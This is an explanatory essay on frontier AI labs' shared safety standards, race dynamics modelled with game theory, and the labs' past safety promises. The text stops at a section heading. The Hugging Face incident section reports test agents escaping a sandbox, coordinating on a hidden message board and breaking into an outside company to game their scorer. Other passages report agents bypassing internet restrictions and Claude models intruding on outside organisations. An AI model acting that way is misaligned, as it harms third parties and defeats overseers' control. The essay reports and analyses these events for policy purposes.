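# Shared safety standards among frontier AI labs, and what arms control can teach about agreeing on superintelligence

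## What the labs propose to agree on, and why now

Shared safety standards for frontier AI are common rules that competing labs would follow when they build, test and release their most capable systems. Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. As of early December 2026, several labs have endorsed common principles and three have discussed a joint standards body, but no binding agreement among them is known to exist.

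OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (6 November 2025) contains an early and very short version of the idea. OpenAI wrote that frontier labs should agree on shared safety principles and share safety research, what they learn about new risks, and "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics". Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer to cut safety work or move faster because its rivals may do so. OpenAI described no such mechanism. The only candidate it named for a common standard was AI control evaluations, which test whether a developer's monitoring and restrictions would still contain a model that worked against them.

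OpenAI cited building codes and fire standards as a precedent, crediting them with saving countless lives, and did not mention weapons treaties. But governments enforce building codes. Every builder in a city answers to the same inspector, so a careful builder loses little to a careless one, and builders don't need to trust each other. Frontier labs have no common inspector, and some of their competitors work under other governments. Arms control, meaning agreed limits between rivals on weapons or on their testing, numbers or use, deals with parties in that position, which is why the comparison with treaties keeps coming up.

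In the same text, OpenAI argued for little regulation of AI as it then stood, with minimal new burdens for most developers. It made an exception for superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. OpenAI expected ordinary regulation to achieve little there and thought that labs would have to work closely with the agencies of several countries. It also said that the whole field might need to slow down at some point.

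Within a year, OpenAI was asking for more. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), its chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety rules in the United States, industry standards "with or without government support", and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed two principles for such standards. The first is a limit, adjustable over time, on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. The second is that a lab should pass each successive capability threshold (a stated level of ability that triggers further safeguards or a halt) only after showing that its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI complained that it now makes serious safety decisions without knowing whether other labs hold themselves to comparable standards.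 The essay does not specify a figure for any threshold or who would enforce one. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the proposed limits "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

### Principles, standards, agreements and treaties

Public discussion of these proposals runs together four things that differ in what they oblige anyone to do.

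A principle is a stated aim. The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III launched in London on 4 December 2026, say that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms" (The National, *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*, 2026). A company can sincerely endorse this principle without changing anything it does, because the principle doesn't specify what share is proportionate or which harms are foreseeable.

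A standard is a requirement that somebody can test. In August 2026, OpenAI adopted one for every model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. It requires automated monitoring of the model's chain of thought, the working notes the model writes before it acts, during all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which the model uses tools. An auditor with access to the logs could check whether the monitor was running. But the rule binds only OpenAI, which can drop it.

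In an agreement, each party accepts a duty on the understanding that the others accept it too. The nearest current example is the accord that six technology companies signed with the White House. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Anyone can check whether a company has met those deadlines, but hiring an auditor doesn't show that its models are safe.

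In November 2026, ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" together with Canada and five other states. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that it remains unclear how the call would be enforced, and that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed. Although governments signed it, the call is a joint declaration, closer to a principle than to a treaty. A treaty creates obligations between states, as the Partial Test Ban Treaty did in 1963 when the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom bound themselves not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water.

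Most frontier labs also have a safety framework, a published policy that links levels of capability to required safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, according to Lehane, requires the company to slow or stop work on systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard. Frameworks can contain real standards, but they are not mutual, because no lab has an obligation to any other lab to keep its framework or leave it unchanged.

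### AI in AI research

Part of the urgency in 2026 came from AI systems doing a growing share of AI research. The worry is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, which then do the same. If each generation of models shortens the work on the next, safety researchers have less time between generations, and a lab that stops for two months falls further behind than it would have a few years ago.

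In November 2025 OpenAI said its systems were closer to 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%, and that it expected them to make only very small discoveries in 2026. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In September Lehane reported that OpenAI's agents, models that use tools and act over many steps, performed some research tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days.

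All of this is the companies' testimony about their own products, and writing most of the code is a much smaller achievement than deciding what to try next. There are similar published results outside AI development. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic said in October that one of its models had designed quantum circuits in a loop with an automated evaluator, with no human input between rounds, and that some of the designs beat earlier published ones by a factor of ten or more. This is evidence that models can run a narrow research cycle when a machine can score each attempt, but much of AI research has no automated way to score attempts.

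People also disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, largely because they define it differently. Lehane defined the fully autonomous kind as AI systems independently driving successive generations of more capable AI, and wrote that this "is not happening today". The law firm Holland & Knight, summarising Amodei's case for slowing down, used the term for any use of AI to speed up the development of more capable AI, and by that definition it has begun. Amodei distinguishes AI assistance in development from the full version, in which an AI builds its successor without human participation, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A lab could promise in good faith not to pursue recursive self-improvement and mean either the broad or the fully autonomous kind. An agreement that used the term as a trigger would therefore have to specify how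 far human involvement must fall, and at which stages of development, to meet it.

### The Hugging Face incident

The other cause was an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was using a test suite named ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was supposed to have no contact with the internet or other agents. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards it applies to released models because it wanted to see the full ability of the models it was testing. The agents got out through an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

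According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on its models reached the public internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, running code on 41 servers and downloading four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its part on 21 July.

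OpenAI let in two outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a message board that one of them had improvised inside the package service, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack.

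The agents attacked Hugging Face for a surprisingly minor reason, which was to score well on their assigned tasks. Many had tasks that nobody could solve as set. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been answered correctly by any of its models before the incident, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to generate the expected answers without doing the tasks. In their written reasoning, however, they assumed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got the answers, so they looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI put more weight on the search for solutions online. The scorer did not check the agents' methods, so the break-in did not improve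 their scores. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

OpenAI had several chances to catch this earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, responders traced an alarm from a monitoring tool to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the package service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors but did not run them on these evaluations. It later estimated that the August version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

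The counts of agents and messages are fairly solid, because the investigators had a dump of the board and about 1,300 transcripts. But they spent six days on OpenAI's premises and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the period under study and could redact non-public information, though the investigators say they disclosed any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they worded some of the report to avoid scaring other companies off such inquiries, but they stand by the findings. They did not cover the earlier events in training or OpenAI's handling of the incident, which were outside their scope. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the missed warnings, although that account is unflattering enough to be credible.

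OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release and held back its largest planned training run. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, also called it a warning shot and added that it might be the last one.

It is less obvious that the incident calls for an agreement among labs. OpenAI could have run its monitors or stopped the June evaluation without asking any competitor, and it has not needed anyone's consent for its repairs since then. The incident is still a strong argument for a common standard, because OpenAI failed to contain models it was testing, which is close to the one subject on which it had suggested a standard eight months before, and the damage fell on a company that had no say in the test. The argument for slowing down together depends on two further claims.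 The first is OpenAI's expectation that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon reach comparable capabilities, so one lab's caution protects people only for a while. The second is that the repairs delayed OpenAI's work at the frontier, a delay that a less careful rival would avoid.

Those claims were central to the case for slowing down in September. Amodei cited the incident in an essay of 12 September that called for labs to slow capability gains deliberately. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Three days later, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin argued that the industry's competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely.

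### From endorsement to agreement

Reaching an agreement takes several steps, each of which depends on the ones before it. The drafters need to understand how the race undermines safety work, because a rule that leaves the incentive to race unchanged will fail. They also need to review what the labs have already promised and which promises they kept. They can then write obligations specific enough that a violation would be clear, and set up a body to maintain and audit them. The terms must also be lawful, and Holland & Knight warns that American courts could treat a pact among competitors to slow development as an illegal restriction of output. Arms-control treaties offer decades of experience with limits between rivals, some of which held, but the differences between AI and weapons determine which methods carry over. Verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement,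 is the hardest method to transfer. The last step is to extend the arrangement to governments, and to the firms and rival states that would rather stay out.

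## How a race erodes safety, and what an agreement has to change

A lab that slows down gives something up, and what it gains depends on whether its rivals slow down too. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, can show when labs end up racing even though they would all like to be careful. Its models are far simpler than the AI industry, but they show which quantities an agreement would have to change.

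### Why a promise is not enough

Suppose two labs each decide whether to race or to restrain their development so that safety work can keep up. The table gives each lab's payoff for every outcome, with Lab A's first. The numbers are illustrative and combine profit, influence and the risk of a disaster.

| | Lab B restrains | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Lab A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

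If Lab B holds back, Lab A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for Lab A whatever Lab B does, and the same is true for Lab B. So both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and only the order of the payoffs matters. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes the same point about a similar table. It presents that table as the reasoning behind the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work), and then disputes it.

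A promise to hold back doesn't change any number in the table, and a lab that believes its rival's promise has more to gain from racing (5 instead of 3) than one that expects the rival to race (1 instead of 0).

### How soon a breach must come to light

Labs make this choice repeatedly, which gives them a reason for restraint that the one-off game leaves out. Suppose each lab holds back until it discovers that the other has raced, and then races for good. A lab that keeps holding back gets a payoff of 3 in every period, while a lab that cheats gets 5 per period until the other responds and 1 per period after that.

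Let k be the number of periods before the response, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a lab gives to the next period relative to the present one. If a period is a month and δ is 0.9, a payoff next month counts for 90% of the same payoff today. Restraint pays if

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ^k) + 1 × δ^k,

which simplifies to

δ^k ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

If the other labs respond to a breach after one period, δ must be at least 0.5, so even a rather impatient lab would keep the deal. If they respond after four periods, δ must be about 0.84, and after twelve, about 0.94. An agreement can do little to make labs more patient, but it can shorten the time before the others notice a breach and act on it. Faster detection therefore helps most. Penalties also help, since they reduce the payoff of 5 from a breach, but only after somebody has found the breach.

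The calculation assumes that the other labs can still respond when they discover the cheating. By then, a lab that raced in secret might have a decisive lead, meaning that no rival could catch up or punish it. Suppose that each period of secret racing brings a 5% chance of such a lead, after which the lab keeps its payoff of 5 forever. Restraint then requires (0.95 × δ)^k ≥ 0.5. With a response after four periods, the necessary δ rises from 0.84 to 0.89. Once the response takes fourteen periods, even a lab that valued the future as highly as the present (δ = 1) would do better by cheating.

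An inspection schedule has to limit how much progress a lab can make before a breach is detected, and AI research has been getting faster. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a breach that stayed hidden for three months would yield as much progress as a six-month breach would have a year earlier. A schedule that was adequate when the parties signed could later become too slow.

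A more elaborate model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a similar result under some conditions. Two profit-maximising firms each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can sustain a safe pace when this risk is high relative to the profit from extra capability, but not when it is low. In between, either joint racing or joint pacing can be stable, so the firms can remain stuck in a race even though both would earn more by pacing.

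Even a small incentive can keep such a race going. In one of their examples, a firm with a slight lead slows to the speed of safety research while its rival keeps racing, then resumes racing when the rival catches up. It earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. A profit-maximising firm would therefore reject the slowdown, even though the same slowdown would have led to lasting safety with a rival willing to match it.

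Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide new capabilities until deployment, as real labs do when they use models internally before release. In the middle range of risk, firms can sustain a safe pace only if the delay before rivals detect a new capability stays below a cutoff. When the risk is low, even the fastest detection can't sustain a safe pace, but when it is high, firms can sustain one despite any fixed delay. Joint racing also remains stable at every delay, so quick detection can make a safe pace possible but doesn't guarantee it. Nobody has measured the real risk well enough to say which range the labs are in.

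### When assurance would be enough

The prisoner's dilemma may be the wrong game, because a lab that races alone could suffer from a disaster it causes. If that risk is large, the 5 in the table is too high. If it is 2 instead and the other payoffs stay the same, Lab A prefers to hold back if Lab B does (3 against 2), and to race only if Lab B races (1 against 0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others.

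In a stag hunt, the labs need assurance more than punishment. With these payoffs, Lab A should hold back if it thinks Lab B is at least 50% likely to do the same. The requirement gets stricter as the number of labs grows. If any one of five rivals could spoil the outcome by racing, and each decided independently, Lab A would need to be about 87% confident that each would hold back.

When asked at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange and models a race in which stopping is permanent. When risk is low, each firm wants to keep racing regardless of what its rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. When risk is high, each wants to stop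 only if the other stops too.

In the model, a firm may also suspect that its rival would never stop. Every equilibrium then ends in disaster if trust is low, while at moderate levels of trust the firms may stop at once or race to the end. In this middle range, initial improvements in monitoring can make matters worse, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and see. Fast enough detection removes that temptation. One practical answer is for the parties to slow down on the same date, so that nobody has to go first.

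Public statements can't show which game the labs are in. A lab would call for everyone to slow down in either game, because even in a prisoner's dilemma it gains from its rivals' restraint. Its response to good evidence that rivals have slowed, or its internal plans for that case, would be more informative, since a lab slows down too in a stag hunt but speeds up in a prisoner's dilemma. Its attitude to inspection would also help distinguish the two. A lab that only needs assurance should be willing to accept some burden to let others check it, while one that hopes to cheat will want strict checks on everyone else.

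*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. A lab that thinks disaster is unlikely may see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, while a more worried competitor sees a stag hunt. Assurance that others will hold back won't be enough to restrain the first lab. Shared tests of dangerous capabilities could narrow that disagreement, so they would be useful even before anyone agreed on limits. The paper also argues that racing promotes secrecy, which makes both assurance and public debate harder.

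### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so choosing more safety makes a team less likely to win. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI is safe, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

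A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, which assumes that it hurts all firms equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, every team knows every other team's capability. The runner-up can overtake the leader by setting its safety level below the leader's by more than the gap in capability. When enmity is 1, this is worth doing whenever the leader's safety level exceeds the gap, because the runner-up prefers winning dangerously to losing. The leader therefore cuts its own safety level until it equals the gap. A leader 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. When enmity is lower, the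 leader can be more cautious, and its safety level equals the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. When two teams are evenly matched, safety falls almost to zero.

Solving the model with enmity of 1, and with capability spread evenly over a range twice as wide as the safety scale, gives these average risks of disaster:

| | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
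|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous, because the front-runners are likely to be closer together. Enmity also raises the risk; with two teams and full information, halving enmity lowers the risk from 42% to 23%. Surprisingly, knowing where they stand can also make teams less safe, because a team that sees a close rival can tell whether cutting safety would win it the race. But if enmity is one half and the capability range is only as wide as the safety scale, letting two teams see each other's capability reduces the risk from 56% to 42%, because some leaders learn that they are far enough ahead to be careful.

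This is compatible with the case for faster detection because the two results concern different information. Detection reveals whether a rival is keeping the agreement, while in *Racing to the Precipice* teams learn how capable their rivals are. The teams also choose their safety levels only once, so, as Fudenberg and Koh observe, the model leaves out how firms watch and respond to each other. An agreement could try to separate the two kinds of information by having inspectors confirm that a lab is within its limits without revealing how close it is to the next breakthrough. The separation would be imperfect because labs can already compare released models on public benchmarks, but it could still work for unannounced models.

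In the version where each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams choose less safety than stronger ones. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same tendency. If real labs behave this way, an agreement that binds only the leaders leaves out the firms with the strongest reason to neglect safety.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who all had ties to OpenAI at the time, were more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They treated safety as a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit from cooperation but each has a reason to leave it to others. They argued that cooperation is easier when developers trust each other, gain a lot if all cooperate, and lose a lot if none do. It is also easier when developers lose little if they cooperate and another doesn't,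 and gain little by being the one that doesn't. In the payoff table, these last two conditions mean raising the 0 and lowering the 5. For example, a lab loses less by coming second if the leader shares the benefits of its lead. Joint safety research also makes it easier for every lab to be careful.

How long the race lasts matters as well. *To regulate or not* (Han and colleagues, 2019) models developers who choose safe or unsafe work over many rounds, where unsafe work may lead to a setback that wipes out all their gains. When developers can win quickly, those who ignore safety tend to win, which harms society. But private and public interests conflict only under certain combinations of risk and timing, so Han and colleagues caution against regulating in every case. In their model, setbacks hit only the unsafe developer. This assumption makes carelessness less attractive than it was in the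 Hugging Face incident, where an outside company suffered the break-in.

### The pauses of 2026

In the simplest version of either game, a lab that expects its rivals to race doesn't slow down alone. But OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down alone more than once in 2026.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. It stopped more work in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access. OpenAI later wrote that this pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but did not say how much time it lost. On 28 September, it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

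Anthropic paused some training over the summer after finding that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. Product teams stopped building new features in the meantime. These criteria are close to what an agreement could use, because they tie the end of a pause to a result instead of a date.

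In these cases the labs had something to repair, so they might have stopped even without rivals. Anthropic's next delay is a better test. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to secure the model's weights (its learned numbers) against theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour fits what people intend). In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident or credible worry about one had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

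He called six weeks a "very substantial" delay, since the leading American labs are seldom more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. But the delay applied only to pre-training, other work could continue, and the public has only Anthropic's word for how soon the run would otherwise have begun. The company also introduced a 14-day wait before it may use any new model that advances the frontier to help with research on making future models more capable. Lotz reports that Amodei considers this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

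It is unclear whether rivals followed. Anthropic's summer pause came soon after OpenAI's, but both had just discovered that their models had attacked outsiders, which would explain the timing even if neither lab influenced the other. OpenAI did follow Anthropic in promising to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to a lab's systems and staff. There is less evidence on training time. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, two days after OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra, although Google restricted access at first and must have planned the launch well before the halt. No competitor is known to have matched the six-week delay by early December, but that was only days after the announcement.

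The pauses show that labs can stop for weeks when they think they must, but not that they will stop for longer or when stopping would lose them the lead. Anthropic had withdrawn an earlier pledge to pause, and Futurism quoted its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that a unilateral commitment made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Rivals also can't plan around pauses that labs don't announce in advance and nobody can check. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He added that the labs still seemed to be missing serious preventative controls, a fair warning that the value of a pause depends on the work labs do during it.

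### The case for competition

Some people think that these models exaggerate the danger of competition or leave out its benefits. Amodei, who also wants the industry to slow down, makes the best version of this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "race to the top", in which a lab that behaves responsibly attracts better staff and puts pressure on others to copy it. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few do, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and the media. If he is right, safety benefits the lab itself in a way that the payoff table leaves out, and a large enough benefit would make restraint worthwhile even for a lab acting alone.

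Investors didn't punish the November delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI, but one day's trading in a company listed for less than two weeks is weak evidence of why the price rose.

Competition may also have helped safety research by producing models worth studying. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could barely act on their own or deceive anyone. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, slowing down has only recently become useful. OpenAI defends commercial competition on political grounds, arguing that it gives people a choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. An agreement among a few leading labs could weaken that protection.

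Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt the race for another reason, arguing that the prize for winning may be smaller than racers assume and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. A lab or country that took both points into account might find that racing was against its own interest. That would make an agreement easier to reach, since the parties would mainly have to correct a mistake about what they stand to gain or lose.

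Amodei concedes that a race to the top works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race for better safety practices, which is not worth it if even the best practices are still inadequate. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can get others to improve their safety practices from second place, though less strongly.

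Both effects are probably real, but they apply to different parts of a lab's work. Recruits, customers and journalists can reward a lab for publishing a policy or letting evaluators in, but they can't easily reward precautions they don't see. These include postponing a training run without telling anyone, or switching on monitors during an internal test, which OpenAI failed to do before the break-in at Hugging Face. An agreement would therefore add most by covering work inside the labs before release, where reputation is weakest.

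## What the labs have already promised, and how well they kept it

Since 2018 the leading labs have made or joined at least eight sets of safety promises, which anyone drafting an agreement could build on. Most concern what a company does before releasing a model, and few cover the internal work that customers and journalists can't see. The last two columns of the table matter most for race dynamics, because a lab tempted to break a promise will consider who might notice and what would happen if they did.

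| Promise | Who made it | What they owe | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter, April 2018 | OpenAI alone | To stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that is close to building artificial general intelligence first | Nobody | None |
| White House voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies, later sixteen, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Eight promises, including testing before release, protection of model weights and public reports on capabilities | Nobody | None |
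| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023, and its information-sharing agreement, March 2025 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, later also Amazon and Meta | To tell each other about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | The members | None made public |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies, later twenty, including the Chinese developer Zhipu | To publish a safety framework, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the company's own limits | Nobody | None |
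| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | About two dozen companies at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft; xAI accepted one chapter and Meta refused | To assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and document models | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines under the EU's AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
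| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | An auditor that the company hires | None in law |
| Paris call, 9 November 2026 | Nine or ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, with several governments | To disclose risks, support some outside testing and build ways to shut models down | No body named | None |
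| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December 2026 | Six large companies took part in the drafting, and none formally signed | Ten general principles | Nobody | None |

Only the European code has both an outside checker and a penalty. Both come from a statute, the AI Act, which binds companies that sell general-purpose models in the European Union whether or not they sign the code. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but it is still bound by the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike Google and Meta, joined every collective text in the table that had signatories.

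### Promises made before 2026

OpenAI's Charter contains the most radical promise of the eight. In 2018 OpenAI wrote that it feared the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence would become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building it first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. In the model of *Racing to the Precipice*, doing so would reduce OpenAI's enmity towards such a rival almost to zero, and lower enmity makes every team safer.

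But OpenAI alone decides which rivals qualify and how close they are. Its example of a typical trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, which is within that window. OpenAI did not publicly invoke the clause. It could reply that it was just as close, since the clause applies only to a project that is ahead. The promise is therefore weakest when the labs are equally close to success, which is when the model predicts they will neglect safety most.

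The White House commitments of 2023 were broader and milder. Those about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then released, so a company with only weaker models had promised little. The commitments had no enforcement clause. The Federal Trade Commission can act against American companies that deceive consumers, and knowingly breaking a public promise might qualify, but someone would first have to discover the breach.

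The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for the largest AI developers. Its 2025 agreement is unusual because it commits the labs to tell each other about ways to break or misuse their models, attempts to do so, and dangerous new abilities. Outsiders can't tell how much the members share. A fair test would be whether a lab that sees its agents reach the internet against the rules, as OpenAI did in late May 2026, warns the others before those agents do damage.

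At the Seoul summit, each company promised to set limits on severe risk and to publish a framework explaining how it would stay within them. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risk it couldn't keep within those limits. But each company sets its own limits and judges whether it has reached them, so two companies could both comply while one ran far greater risks than the other.

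### The White House accord and the Paris call

Donald Trump announced the White House accord as a way for the companies to police themselves (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). He called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force. Oddly, each company must hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due. Because the company pays the auditor and helps define the controls, the audit gives competitors only modest assurance, but it would let an outside professional see work that no outsider sees now.

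The Paris call is more detailed. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and lists nine states and nine companies. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported six states and ten companies. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and leaves out Sakana AI. BetaKit reports that the call remains open to new endorsements, so late additions may explain the extra states, but not the missing company. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign.

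The call's strongest promise is "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. In Europe, the AI Act already sets some such standards. But OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the United States, where OpenAI was still asking for mandatory national rules in September. So for much of their work, the two labs have promised to obey standards that do not yet exist.

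The call adds several qualifications when it addresses developers. They will support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices and arrangements, so a lab that already admits some evaluators could comply without changing anything. Developers also accept that their internal governance must include real-time monitoring for new capabilities, rigorous internal testing and reporting lines that protect their own researchers.

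The signatories also promised to build fail-safe mechanisms to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use", but they didn't specify when they must use them. The promise would have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI could already have stopped those agents and chose not to.

The wording is weakest on warnings. The parties commit in general terms to information sharing and early-warning systems, but for serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI, they only "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing news of them quickly, and exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. Governments promised more firmly to give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels. Developers also acknowledged the danger of abliteration, which means editing a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse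 harmful requests, but they didn't commit to any specific action on it. They may have been cautious because several signatories publish or host open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. Both criticisms are fair. The call may become most useful later, if its plan for common evaluation methods and a public repository of test results produces figures that outsiders can use to compare labs.

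### The Dumfries House Principles

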